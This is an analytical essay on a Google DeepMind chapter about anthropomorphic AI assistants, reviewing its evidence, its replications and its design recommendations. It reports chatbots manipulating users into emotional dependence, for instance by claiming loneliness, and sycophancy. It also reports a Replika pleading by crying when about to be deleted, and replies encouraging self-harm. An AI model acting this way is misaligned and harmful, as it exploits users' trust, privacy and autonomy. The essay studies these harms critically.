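# Canfer Akbulut and colleagues on human-like AI assistants: the anthropomorphism chapter of "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

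## The chapter and the research it builds on

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. In April 2024 Canfer Akbulut, Verena Rieser, Laura Weidinger, Arianna Manzini and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind published a study of what may happen when people do this with AI assistants. It is Chapter 10 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024). Akbulut and colleagues argue that human-like features in an assistant's words, voice, looks or behaviour lead users to trust it and grow attached to it, and that this exposes them to manipulation, dependence and loss of privacy.

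For this chapter, Akbulut and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no experiments of their own. They drew on what psychologists, roboticists and human–computer interaction researchers had found about earlier machines, and reasoned from there to assistants that barely existed when they wrote. Their conclusions therefore depend a good deal on how solid the older research is and how far it applies to these assistants.

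### The report and its definition of an assistant

The report has 57 authors, most of them at Google and the rest at universities and research centres. They wanted to work out the ethical and social problems of advanced assistants before the technology spread, because they thought that waiting for certainty would probably mean acting too late. Their method, which they call "sociotechnical speculative ethics", is to imagine technology that does not exist yet while staying consistent with evidence about existing systems, their users and the society around them. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this method, saying that experiments and public participation could clarify "many of the empirical conjectures" in the report. Google also had a stake in the subject. A few weeks after publication, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AI assistants as central to the company's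 plans.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in natural language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. "Agent" here means software that perceives its surroundings and acts towards a goal without step-by-step direction. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, an assistant books a restaurant by asking about food, place and time, checking the user's calendar, searching the web, presenting options and then filling in the restaurant's form. A calculator falls outside the definition because it follows a fixed procedure. To meet the user's expectations, an assistant should not only follow instructions but also avoid steps that would surprise the user, or check before taking them.

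The definition depends on what developers intend the system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is malfunctioning but is still an assistant. The definition also leaves out moral criteria, so an assistant that harms its user qualifies too.

The term "natural language" is the most important part of the definition for Chapter 10. Akbulut and her co-authors count language itself as a human-like feature, so no assistant under this definition can be wholly free of such features, though developers can still choose how much human-likeness to add. Gabriel said in an interview, *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* by Hendrix (2024), that the human-likeness of these agents is "almost entailed" by their use of language and their training on human data.

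The definition fits the chapter less well in another respect, because it covers assistants that also book, buy and send things, while Chapter 10 uses "AI" to mean conversational AI, systems whose main purpose is dialogue. Much of the chapter's evidence on attachment comes from users of Replika, a companion chatbot (a conversational AI sold as a friend or partner). People may not bond with software that runs their errands in the same way they bond with software they sought out for company, and the chapter does not address this question separately.

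Chapter 10 is in the part of the report on interactions between a user and an assistant. The chapter before it covers influence, from rational persuasion to manipulation and coercion, and the three after it cover appropriate relationships, trust and privacy. Akbulut and her co-authors refer the reader to these chapters for nearly every harm they name, because they are concerned mainly with what human-likeness leads to. Gabriel told Hendrix that he almost considers anthropomorphism "a gateway question".

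### The conference version

In October 2024 the same five people published a second version, *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They kept the argument, the order of the sections and most of the wording. Rieser moved from second author to last.

Most of the changes from the chapter to the paper are cuts, including the cross-references to other chapters. The chapter's table sorts nineteen human-like features into three groups (statements about the system itself, statements about its relation to the user, and outward appearance), while the paper lists them without grouping. The chapter's discussion of more distant harms opens with a caveat that many are speculative, followed by the example of the smartphone, a former novelty that changed how people socialise and look for information. The paper omits this passage, which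 contains the main historical precedent for the forecast. The paper also moves a footnote on weighing a feature's benefits against its risks into the main text and drops one of its questions, whether matching harms and benefits one to one gives an accurate picture.

Some edits change the strength of a claim. The chapter's claim that people "readily assume" that a thing with a superficial likeness to humans has beliefs and emotions became "may assume" in the paper. Akbulut and colleagues also removed a sentence stating that users routinely anthropomorphise software capable of dialogue. In the new abstract, they grant that the effects of anthropomorphic AI are "often benign", a concession missing from the chapter's synopsis. However, they also dropped a caution that the features in the table are not all harmful in themselves. Overall, the paper is more careful than the chapter, so it is fairer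 to test the argument in that version.

### Why people see humans in things

Both versions use the word "anthropomorphic" for systems as well as for what people perceive in them. It helps to distinguish an assistant's human-like features, or cues, from anthropomorphism, which is how a user responds to them. A developer can add these features without causing users to anthropomorphize the assistant.

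The chapter's account of the user's role in anthropomorphism comes mainly from *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). The three psychologists noticed that anthropomorphism is common but varies a great deal, and they proposed three factors to explain when people do it.

One factor is knowledge. People can't see inside another being, so they infer what goes on there from what they know best, which is humans. In *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review on children and voice assistants, Festerling and Siraj (2022) divide this knowledge into the experience of being oneself and the experience of other people. Anything that brings humans to mind makes people more likely to draw on this knowledge. For robots, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists cues such as a human shape, a voice, gestures and the impression that the robot belongs to one's own group.

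People also want to understand what other agents are doing and to deal with them competently, which Epley and colleagues call effectance motivation. When a machine behaves unpredictably and its behaviour matters, a human explanation such as "it's annoyed with me" comes easily and makes the machine's next move seem easier to predict. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that children give human traits to the natural world for the same reason, to make sense of things they do not yet understand.

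The remaining factor is the desire for company. On this theory, people who feel cut off from others should anthropomorphise more. In support, the chapter cites an experiment by Eyssel and Reich (2013), who made participants more aware of their own loneliness and found that they then saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like. Because the experimenters induced the feeling, the result is evidence of causation, not just correlation. However, their report is only two pages long, and being reminded of loneliness in a laboratory is different from being lonely for years. On lasting loneliness, the chapter cites Siemon and colleagues (2022), who say that persistently lonely people are likely to seek out virtual companions and form human-like attachments to them. Akbulut and colleagues infer that such people may be more prone to anthropomorphic perception. That may well be so, but a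 lonely person could want a companion without mistaking its nature.

The theory is in some tension with the chapter's use of it. Akbulut and colleagues describe anthropomorphic perceptions as "largely involuntary", whereas Epley and colleagues set out to explain why they come and go. The two can be reconciled, since a response may be automatic once triggered and still depend on the trigger and the person's state at the time. Akbulut and colleagues themselves say that some cue has to start the process. This variability is useful for their purposes because designers can change the cues, even though they can't change the reflex.

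### Computers as social actors

In 1994 Clifford Nass and his colleagues published "Computers are social actors", a set of experiments in which people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and perceived them as agents, even though they knew they were dealing with machines.

The politeness experiment shows how the method worked. People judge an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks "how did I do?" than when a third party asks about the interviewer. Nass's team had Stanford undergraduates take a lesson on a computer, which showed them twenty facts about American culture, tested them on twelve questions and then displayed their results along with praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the lesson and the scoring on adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent", some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. The program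 had no face or voice and never used the word "I", yet ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The gap was large, but each group had only ten students.

Nass and his collaborator Byron Reeves offered an evolutionary explanation. Human brains developed in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, so social cues trigger social responses whatever their source, and experience with computers should make no difference. They distinguished these responses from anthropomorphism, by which they meant a conscious belief that the machine has human traits. Akbulut and colleagues treat the two as one, but the distinction matters in practice. If people behave socially towards a machine without believing anything false about it, then correcting their beliefs, for instance with a notice that they are talking to an AI, may not change their behaviour.

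Later researchers revised the idea. As Akbulut and colleagues report it, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) held that people adjust how sociably they behave to the cues a particular machine gives off, rather than applying one social script to all technology. The chapter's argument depends on this version, because it implies that designers' choices affect how people respond to an assistant. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* and *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* instead emphasize that users may now rely on separate "human–media" scripts. According to the second paper, people develop these scripts through long experience with machines. If so, research on human relationships would become a poorer guide to how people relate to assistants as they get used to them.

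A later study also failed to reproduce the original finding. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original script closely. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or on one in another room. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty. In the early 1990s people used computers mainly for typing and email, so a computer that taught and praised was strange to them. She concludes that the effect occurs with emerging technology and wears off. She also allows that students today may assume all computers share data through the cloud, and so were polite to both. The scores are compatible with that, because the same-computer rating hardly changed between the two studies while the other-room rating rose, though comparing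 two samples thirty years apart gives rough evidence at best. The original result may also have been partly due to chance, since each group had ten students.

Akbulut and colleagues do not cite this replication, which appeared eleven months before their conference paper. It probably weakens their argument less than its title suggests, because they had already taken up the cue-based version of the theory, and the desktop tutor lacked almost every cue that a modern assistant has. *Linguistic perspective-taking* argues similarly that the effect should hold for language models because they are still new and have richer social cues. But if novelty is the reason, the effect should fade with familiarity. Akbulut and colleagues instead expect harm to become more likely as AI agents become more common in daily life, and the psychology alone cannot settle which is right.

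### Robots and voice assistants

After desktop computers and before chatbots, developers built some machines to be human-like. Across many studies of social robots, people liked and trusted the more human-like ones better. One exception is in healthcare, where, according to work Akbulut and colleagues cite, a human-like robot can make people ashamed and reluctant to share important information. This conflicts with the chapter's main argument that human-likeness leads people to reveal more. Both effects could be real in different settings, but the chapter doesn't explain when to expect each.

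Voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant are closer to the assistants in the report. They usually have no body beyond a phone or smart speaker, and research on them has concentrated on voice and personality. Chérif and Lemoine (2019) found that a realistic voice gave people more emotional trust in an assistant than a synthetic one did, and a stronger sense that someone was present. Moussawi and Benbunan-Fich (2021) linked fluent speech to impressions of intelligence and competence, which make people more likely to hand over more tasks. These findings point to the problem with trust that the chapter describes later, since a pleasant voice doesn't show that an assistant can do the job.

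Most commercial voice assistants of that generation were rule-based and chose their replies from a large stock. Designers wrote the jokes and playful lines by hand, but users still got the impression of a consistent character. Some expected the assistant to understand and produce language as they did, and were frustrated when it failed at things a person with that voice and manner could have done.

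When an assistant sounded female, people applied their stereotypes about women to it. Akbulut and colleagues take this to mean that once a thing seems human in one respect, people extend other human categories to it, including some that make no sense for a machine.

The finding closest to Akbulut and colleagues' worry about attachment comes from Moussawi (2018). Users who felt familiarity and affinity with their voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one, though they should have accepted the replacement if they saw the assistant only as a tool. Akbulut and colleagues see a suggestion of emotional dependence here. That reading is fair but strong, because the evidence is users' own reports, and people also keep old devices out of habit or to avoid setting up new ones. The study is better evidence that some users had grown fond of their assistants than that they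 depended on them.

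## How human-like features could lead to harm

Akbulut and colleagues compiled their table of human-like features from an earlier taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) and from their own review of robots and voice assistants. In condensed form it looks like this:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about itself | Personal pronouns; a personal history; inner states; claims to be human; preferences and opinions; needs and desires; physical activities; membership of a human group | "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger"; "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" |
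| Statements about its relation to the user | Feelings towards the user; a relationship such as friendship; similarity to the user; memory of the user; dependence on the user | "I remember you telling me you were a fan of this band"; "I feel lonely when you're not around" |
| Outward appearance | A human-like avatar, face, voice, movement or name; looks that suggest a gender or other group | Replika's avatars; the name Alexa |

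Some of these features, such as the word "I", are hard to avoid, while others are entirely made up. A persona usually combines several, for example a woman's name and voice, a dislike of pop music and a youth spent in Shanghai.

The grouping does not distinguish true statements from false ones. An assistant that stores notes on its user can truthfully mention the user's favourite band, and a user who wants concert tickets will find that useful. If the assistant says it is lonely, it claims a feeling that, according to the chapter, no such system has. A rule against false claims would therefore forbid the claim of loneliness but allow the mention of the band, though either could make a user feel close to the assistant.

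*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later examined wording in more detail. It draws on 395 exchanges from 50 sources, many of them news articles and social media posts, in which someone had described a language system as human-like or harmful. It sorts the systems' wording into 19 types of expression, several of which are not in the chapter's table. These include expressions of vulnerability, such as a chatbot's request that a user respect its boundaries, and claims to a right to privacy, such as the complaint from Microsoft's Bing Chat that a journalist had written about a conversation that was "supposed to be private". They also include moral judgement and self-assessment, which covers admissions of mistakes and doubts.

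Self-assessment is a difficult case for anyone using such a list to decide what to remove. A phrase like "I'm not quite sure" can keep users from relying on a wrong answer, but it also sounds like a person who knows their own limits. DeVrio and colleagues point out that even "I'm just a language model!" can seem human-like, because it suggests self-knowledge.

DeVrio and colleagues did not test how readers respond. They marked anything that someone might plausibly see as human-like, so the types they list are only possible cues, and some may have little effect. In one exchange, a chatbot proposed brunch and the user asked how an AI could do that. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to dismiss a claim about something software could conceivably do, such as watching someone through a webcam. If so, the most human-like statements are not necessarily the most misleading.

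### Designed and accidental features

Developers choose some human-like features, including names, voices, avatars, emojis and the "typing" icon from messaging apps. Others come from the training text. People wrote most of it, including accounts of their childhoods and the films that made them cry, so a model that learns to predict such text will produce similar statements about itself. Akbulut and her co-authors add that later training, meant to make a model helpful or harmless, may introduce other human-like habits that nobody intended.

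As evidence, the chapter reports that a fifth of all dialogues in common training sources contain claims that would be anthropomorphic coming from an AI. This figure simplifies the results of *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022), in which crowdworkers rated about 900 two-turn exchanges from nine sources, judging among other things whether a machine could truthfully give the reply. They judged about 20% of the replies taken from Reddit impossible for a machine to give truthfully. The share was close to zero for dialogues about tasks such as restaurant bookings, and about half for a set of short character descriptions that researchers use to give chatbots a persona. It was about a third for replies from Blender, a 2020 chatbot trained on a similar mixture of data.

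These differences make it harder to separate designed features from accidental ones. A developer who trains a chatbot on invented personas may not intend any particular false claim, but still chose data that makes such claims likely. The ratings are also rough, since only about four people judged each exchange, and they measure whether a statement could be true of a machine, not whether it leads a user to see the machine as a person.

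How much of this reaches users depends on what developers do next. According to the chapter, they train most general-purpose assistants to deny being human or sentient, though the systems occasionally fail and say they want to be free or describe a life they never had. Makers of companion chatbots instead encourage users to believe the product has feelings, sometimes including love for the user.

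### From feature to harm

According to the chapter, seeing an assistant as human-like can lead to harm through trust and emotional attachment, but is unlikely to do harm by itself. A human-like feature leads the user to perceive something like a person, and with repeated contact the user comes to trust the assistant or feel a bond with it. The user then behaves differently, for instance by revealing more or leaving decisions to the assistant, and this behaviour exposes them to harm.

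Akbulut and her co-authors accept calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. They worry about affect-based trust, which rests on feeling close to the assistant. Because closeness is no evidence of ability, this kind of trust can grow even when the assistant has done nothing to earn it.

Suppose a user called Graham has moved to a new town after a divorce and uses an assistant to plan his week. It suggests a concert and adds, "I remember you telling me you were a fan of this band." Nobody else in town knows that about him, and he begins to feel that the assistant is interested in him. After a weekend away he opens it and reads, "I feel lonely when you're not around." He is touched, and soon he is talking to it most evenings. He trusts it because it is kind to him, although he has only seen it book tickets. Eventually he tells it about his debts, which he has hidden from his brother,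 and when it recommends a loan, he takes out the loan without asking anyone else. The loan is a bad one, and a company now has a record of his finances and his state of mind.

Chapter 11 of the report, on appropriate relationships, helps explain why memory matters so much in a case like Graham's. Unlike a search engine, which just answers queries, an assistant can hold long conversations over months and bring up earlier ones. This gives the user a sense of continuity, and people usually form close, trusting relationships through repeated contact over time. A single laboratory session could easily miss an effect that builds up this way.

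Every step in Graham's story is plausible, but at each one he could have done something else. He might have taken the remark about the band only as a sign of good software. He might also have mentioned his debts because an assistant that handles money needs that information, however it talks. The assistants the report defines need a great deal of personal information to do their job, so the argument is hard to apply to them. To show that human-likeness made the difference, researchers would have to compare people like Graham with similar people whose assistants do the same work in an impersonal style.

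### Five near-term harms

Loss of privacy is the harm that follows most directly from attachment. A user who feels safe tells the assistant things that people normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative, and may reveal more if it responds with sympathy or with confidences of its own. The information goes to a company, or to someone the user knows nothing about, and the user may be unable to take it back. Later models trained on it may reproduce it. When the chapter appeared, OpenAI could use ChatGPT conversations for training unless the user opted out. Akbulut and her co-authors also mention leaks, harassment and blackmail.

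The chapter next discusses manipulation and coercion. A user who is attached to an AI companion may feel bound to agree with its stated opinions, or may let it make their decisions entirely. The chapter argues that this undermines the user's autonomy even if neither the AI nor its developer meant to manipulate anyone, and that a malicious person could exploit the same bond on purpose. The harm is easier to classify as manipulation than as coercion, because influence can weaken a person's reasoning without anyone intending it. Coercion requires some kind of pressure. Chapter 11 suggests that this might come from the attachment itself, since users who can hardly bear to part with an assistant may feel they have no acceptable choice but to go along with it.

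Overreliance means depending on an assistant for support or advice beyond what it can safely give. In the chapter's main example, mental health, an assistant may imitate a sensitive professional most of the time and then fail in a crisis, when the user has nobody else to turn to. Medical, legal and financial advice carry a similar risk. Human-likeness may make overreliance worse, but much of the problem would remain without it, because people also over-rely on machines that don't act like humans. Chapter 11 mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into a harbour. It also cites research in which people in an emergency followed a robot's directions after watching it navigate badly.

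Violated expectations arise when an assistant stops seeming human. Someone who thinks of it as a friend or partner can feel betrayed by a cold or nonsensical reply. Better models should make such lapses rarer, but they might also make the other harms more likely, since fewer mistakes would remind users that they are talking to an AI.

Finally, users may develop a false sense of responsibility for the AI. If they take its expressions of need as genuine, they may feel guilty for neglecting it, spend time and money looking after it, and check on it compulsively. This depends on attachment much more than on trust, because a user can feel sorry for an assistant they think is incompetent. The expressions of vulnerability that DeVrio and colleagues list seem especially relevant here.

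### The Replika studies

Much of the evidence that closeness leads people to reveal more comes from research on Replika by Skjuve and colleagues. According to the doctoral thesis *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), for a study published in 2021 they interviewed 18 people who had established relationships with the chatbot and asked them to look back on how those relationships had developed. Such interviews can show what attachment feels like but not how common it is, because the researchers weren't looking for people who had tried Replika and lost interest.

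*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) followed 25 Replika users through interviews over 12 weeks, beginning near the start of their relationships with the chatbot. Closeness mostly grew gradually, but users differed widely in when they began to confide and in what happened afterwards. Technical faults or unpredictable behaviour could end the relationship. In an overlapping study, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships*, 28 users answered questionnaires every two weeks. Some regarded even talk about their daily activities as personal, so counting only obviously intimate secrets would probably understate how much users feel they are revealing.

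Watching people over time is better than relying on their memories, but it still doesn't establish what causes what. In the chapter, trust leads to self-disclosure. *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* draws on social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen as people reveal more, and reports that growing self-disclosure brought users closer to Replika. Both may be true, in which case each would reinforce the other. All the participants used Replika, which is human-like, so the interviews cannot show how they would have behaved with a less human-like chatbot.

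The chapter's evidence for misplaced guilt comes from *Too human and not human enough* (2022). Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues searched a Replika users' forum on Reddit for mental health terms and analysed 582 posts from 500 accounts, written between 2017 and 2021. One user felt guilty about neglecting a Replika and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another user's Replika "began to cry" when told it was about to be deleted. The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. Users also shared screenshots of replies that encouraged self-harm, and some described a demanding companion in terms that suggested an abusive partner.

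Negative experiences outnumbered positive ones, by 218 posts to 144, but this shows little about ordinary users, because the search terms included words for depression, loneliness and suicide, and people often post on a forum because something has gone wrong. The posts do show that some people suffered in the ways the chapter describes, and that others found real support, including several who had been suicidal. Laestadius and colleagues say they couldn't model how dependence develops because most posts describe a user's experience at only one point in time.

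Laestadius and colleagues also look beyond human-likeness, attributing dependence on Replika to three things together: the user's need for support, a chatbot that at least partly met that need, and the impression that it had feelings and needs of its own. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika. Loneliness could therefore account for some of the attachment and distress, and a lonely user might have relied heavily on a less human-like service if it had helped. But Laestadius and colleagues also cite research on another chatbot, Mitsuku, whose users failed to make friends with it, partly because it was predictable and had no shared history with them. This fits Chapter 11's point about continuity, although the two chatbots differ in many other ways.

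One user wrote that "she's not real" but also that the two of them "really" loved each other. Evidently, people can become attached to a machine while knowing it is one. This is consistent with Nass and Reeves's view that social responses to machines don't require a false belief. The chapter's argument still holds, provided that "perceiving humanness" includes feeling as well as belief.

Later research gives some support for applying findings about companion chatbots to assistants. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) compared heavy users of Replika with heavy users of ChatGPT, using a survey of about 200 people and 30 interviews, and found that the two groups had much in common. It does not show how occasional users respond, and it does not establish cause, which requires random assignment. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control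 Study of Companion Chatbot Use*.

### Shame and disclosure

The chapter claims that human-like care robots make people ashamed and less open, which conflicts with its privacy argument. The evidence for this claim is indirect. Lotz, Calero Valdez and Ziefle (2023), in *Don't Stand so Close to Me*, surveyed 294 people online about receiving care from a robot or a human. The more intimate and shameful the task, the more likely people were to prefer the robot. This supports the chapter's claim only if a robot loses that advantage as it becomes more like a person.

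An older experiment, *The influence of robot anthropomorphism on the feelings of embarrassment* (Bartneck, Bleeker and colleagues, 2010), tested the point more directly. In a mock medical examination, a machine asked 44 Dutch students to undress and take their own temperature. The machine was a plain box with speakers, a robot that sat still and gave curt orders, or the same robot with a moving face and full sentences. On a seven-point scale, average embarrassment was 2.22 with the box, 3.16 with the still robot and 2.77 with the lifelike one. The students were less embarrassed with a box than with a robot, but they were not more embarrassed when the robot behaved more like a human. With about 15 people in each group, the result is only a rough indication.

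The Replika posts suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Several users preferred Replika to people because it listened and did not judge them. It had a friend's warmth but, unlike a human friend, could not think less of them. People may confide most in something that seems human enough to care and machine-like enough not to disapprove. If that is right, making an assistant more human-like would not always lead people to disclose more, and an assistant that seemed capable of disapproval might protect its users' privacy by discouraging them from confiding in it.

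### Harms to society

The chapter also describes three harms that might follow if human-like assistants became widespread. Akbulut and her co-authors call these harms hypothetical and say they cannot guide development on their own, but that developers should take them seriously as a precaution.

All three rest on the idea that people might stop drawing a firm line between humans and human-like machines. On one view, being human depends on a thing's essence, so no imitation can qualify. On another, people draw the line where it marks a useful difference, so it could fade if assistants could do nearly everything people can. The chapter cites two early signs of this. Young children apply what they learn from human-like technology to people, and vice versa, and some adults have come to believe that an AI is sentient. One of these adults was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who argued that the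 company's LaMDA model was a person.

The first of these harms, which the chapter calls degradation, is that human relationships weaken because people prefer assistants that are always available, adaptable and uncritical. People might also begin to treat others as they treat assistants, or apply stereotypes picked up from them, for instance from female-voiced assistants that respond meekly to abuse. In the Replika posts, some users thought that practice with the chatbot had improved their social skills, while others were already worrying about what would happen to their Replika if they met someone.

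Disorientation would come from assistants that tell users only what they like to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. In the chapter's scenario, people become so isolated in their own opinions that they no longer try to understand one another. The main cause is flattery combined with personalisation, and a plain text interface could provide both. According to the chapter, human-likeness makes agreement seem more convincing and deliberate because it appears to come from someone.

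The remaining harm is dissatisfaction. People need relationships in which both sides give something, so a society that replaced many such relationships with AI might leave a great many people unfulfilled. This harm is hard to reconcile with degradation, which requires people to keep choosing assistants over each other. If they found assistants unsatisfying, many would presumably go back to human company, and both problems would shrink. Both could persist only if something stopped people from going back, such as habit, lost social skills or a lack of others still looking for company.

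## When human-like design is acceptable: the report's answer and its rivals

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" addresses how much human-likeness developers should allow through a general standard for a well-behaved assistant, an account of what is good for users, and Chapter 10's procedure for judging individual features, rather than through a single rule.

### A balance among four parties

Gabriel and colleagues describe value alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Others often ask whether an AI system does what one person or group wants. On Gabriel and colleagues' account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, which can happen in six ways. The assistant can pursue its own goals at the expense of the user or society. It can favour the developer over the user or society.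 It can also favour the user over society, or society over the user, for instance when a collective goal restricts the user's freedom too much. They add two cases in which a fault harms the user or society and nobody gains.

Graham began talking to his assistant most evenings after it told him, "I feel lonely when you're not around". If the developer keeps that line because it brings people back, and users like Graham end up worse off, the developer is gaining at their expense. If the line came from the training data and benefits no one, the assistant is still misaligned because it harms the user. The standard therefore covers both designed and accidental features.

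Gabriel and colleagues do not treat favouring the user over the developer as a comparable failure. In their example, strong privacy protections deprive a developer of valuable data. The product might then be commercially unviable, but it could still be aligned. By the same reasoning, a company could not justify the line about loneliness by saying that removing it would reduce revenue.

Deciding what counts as disproportionate is difficult. Gabriel and colleagues think intuition will often be enough, but that principles reached through fair public deliberation should have the final authority. Akbulut and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the industry was far from a consensus on what was permissible for human-like features, and in 2025 there were still no accepted standards for developing such features or dealing with their hazards. The four-party standard can rule out a feature that plainly exploits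 users, but it is less helpful for judging a warm voice that makes an assistant more pleasant to use and also leads users to trust it slightly more than they should.

### Well-being and appropriate relationships

Graham might say that he likes the line about loneliness, and his behaviour would suggest the same. Gabriel and colleagues do not accept this as proof of alignment, because people's choices can be poorly informed or work against their long-term interests. They expect commercial pressure to favour products that people like over products that are good for them.

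Chapter 6 of the report describes three theories of what is good for a person. According to hedonism, it is the balance of pleasure over pain, so an assistant that left Graham happier overall would be good for him. According to desire theories, what is good for him is having his preferences satisfied, though some versions count only the preferences he would have if he were fully informed and had thought clearly. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people whatever they feel about them. On that view, an evening with the assistant might be worth much less than one with his brother, even if Graham enjoyed the evening with the assistant more.

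Gabriel and colleagues do not choose among these theories. They ask developers to be open about which idea of well-being they are using. This is sensible given how much people disagree, but two companies could follow the advice and reach opposite verdicts on the same feature.

Well-being is also hard to measure. Developers have to rely on substitutes such as users' own reports, which can become misleading as people adapt to an assistant. In a study mentioned in Chapter 6, people using deliberately worsened versions of a search system succeeded as often as people using the original, because they had changed how they searched. Graham's satisfaction scores could likewise stay high while he arranged more and more of his life around the assistant.

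Chapter 11 takes four values from human relationships and applies them to assistants:

| Value | What it asks of the relationship | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Its burdens should not consistently outweigh its benefits | Disturbing content or bad advice harms the user |
| Flourishing | The user has room to grow as a person | Constant agreement leaves the user's assumptions unchallenged |
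| Autonomy | The user acts on their own motives and gives valid consent | Someone exploits the user's emotional dependence |
| Care | The developer attends to the needs the product has come to serve | The developer withdraws something the user relies on |

These are minimum conditions. As long as they are met, Gabriel and colleagues leave users to decide what kind of relationship they want with an assistant, since reasonable people differ about this.

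Gabriel and colleagues base their firmest rule about human-likeness on autonomy, which is that developers should not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence. One example is output that makes users believe the assistant missed them. They argue that a person who exploits someone's dependence risks that person's anger or loss of respect, whereas an assistant has no feelings for such reactions to hurt. They suggest borrowing the professional norms of therapists, which combine friendliness with emotional distance. The recommendations in Chapter 20 are much milder. Developers "may consider" limiting first-person language, avoiding human-like images and adding reminders that the assistant is not a person.

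Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, extend this account. They ask how a relationship with an AI supports or undermines a person's autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection to others) as the person's preferences and values change along with the relationship. Chapter 6 had already named these needs and warned that assistants might alter what users want, but the later paper treats that problem as central to alignment. If the assistant helped to create Graham's wish for its company, satisfying the wish is weak evidence that the assistant is good for him. They call for research on real interactions in natural settings, because simulated ones may miss such changes.

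### Judging a feature

Akbulut and colleagues want developers to judge case by case, before adding a human-like feature, whether its benefits justify the likelihood and severity of the harm it might do. They doubt that any standard formula will work, and they leave open whether harms should count for more than benefits and whether a risk of especially severe harm should rule a feature out. Chapter 11's rule against designing for dependence is in effect an exclusion of this kind.

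Developers can use questionnaires and interviews to estimate the harm, but people may not notice that they rely on an assistant too much. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also recommend observing people as they make realistic decisions and following them over time. They want separate research on people who may be more susceptible, including lonely people, children and the elderly.

Developers should test accidental features in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can watch for effects before release. If testers overshare because the assistant is friendly, developers can add privacy protections. If friendliness might lead to dependence, they can have the assistant refer users in crisis to human professionals.

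Some safeguards work on the user's side. The most widely accepted is the AI-status notice, which tells users that they are dealing with an AI. Akbulut and colleagues consider its absence harmful in itself, because people cannot make fully informed decisions about a conversation without knowing what they are talking to. That argument holds even if experiments show that notices do little to change behaviour. Another safeguard is to slow people down, for instance by delaying advice, so that they think about the problem themselves first.

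A delay might have stopped Graham from taking the bad loan, but it would not have made him less attached to the assistant. Privacy protections and crisis referrals likewise limit the damage while leaving the human-like feature in place. That is reasonable when the feature has real benefits, but removing it seems better when its main purpose is to keep people talking.

Removing human-like features has drawbacks too, as Chapter 9 points out in the case of memory. An assistant that remembers less about its users will seem less familiar, and so may have less undue influence over them, but it may also be less useful. Graham's assistant needed to know his taste in music to suggest the right concert, but it could have left out "I remember you telling me". Developers can often change the wording without making the assistant much less useful, although the suggestion alone might still have made Graham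 feel known.

### The Replika update

Taking a feature away can also hurt people who have grown attached to it. In early 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, introduced safety measures that made its companions less familiar with users. Akbulut and colleagues write that warm companions became callous and dismissive. Users said they were "heartbroken" and compared the change to losing a loved one.

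There were good reasons to worry about the product. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, saying the product lacked age checks and gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. But users who had come to depend on their companions had no say in the change.

Akbulut and colleagues recommend that developers who make a product less human-like explain the changes and involve users in making them. The value of care supports this. Gabriel and colleagues argue that developers who let people depend on a product for an important need take on a duty to limit the harm if they withdraw it. Their example is a visually impaired person who turns down a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the developer then discontinues the assistant, that person loses help they relied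 on to get around.

Users' distress at losing a feature makes its harms and benefits harder to weigh after release. Removing the feature may hurt users even if it was not worth adding, and a company could use that distress as an excuse to keep it indefinitely. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for features that encourage attachment than for most others.

### Human-likeness as a design tool

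Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, think research on language models has concentrated too much on risk, and they cite the conference version of the chapter as an example. They regard human-likeness as something designers can turn up or down to help users reach their goals. Familiar ways of talking make a system easier to use, and they point to benefits in teaching, health consultations and psychiatry. Human-like reasoning can also make a system easier to check. If a medical AI explains its recommendation in terms of the patient's benefit and autonomy, a doctor can follow the reasoning and challenge it.

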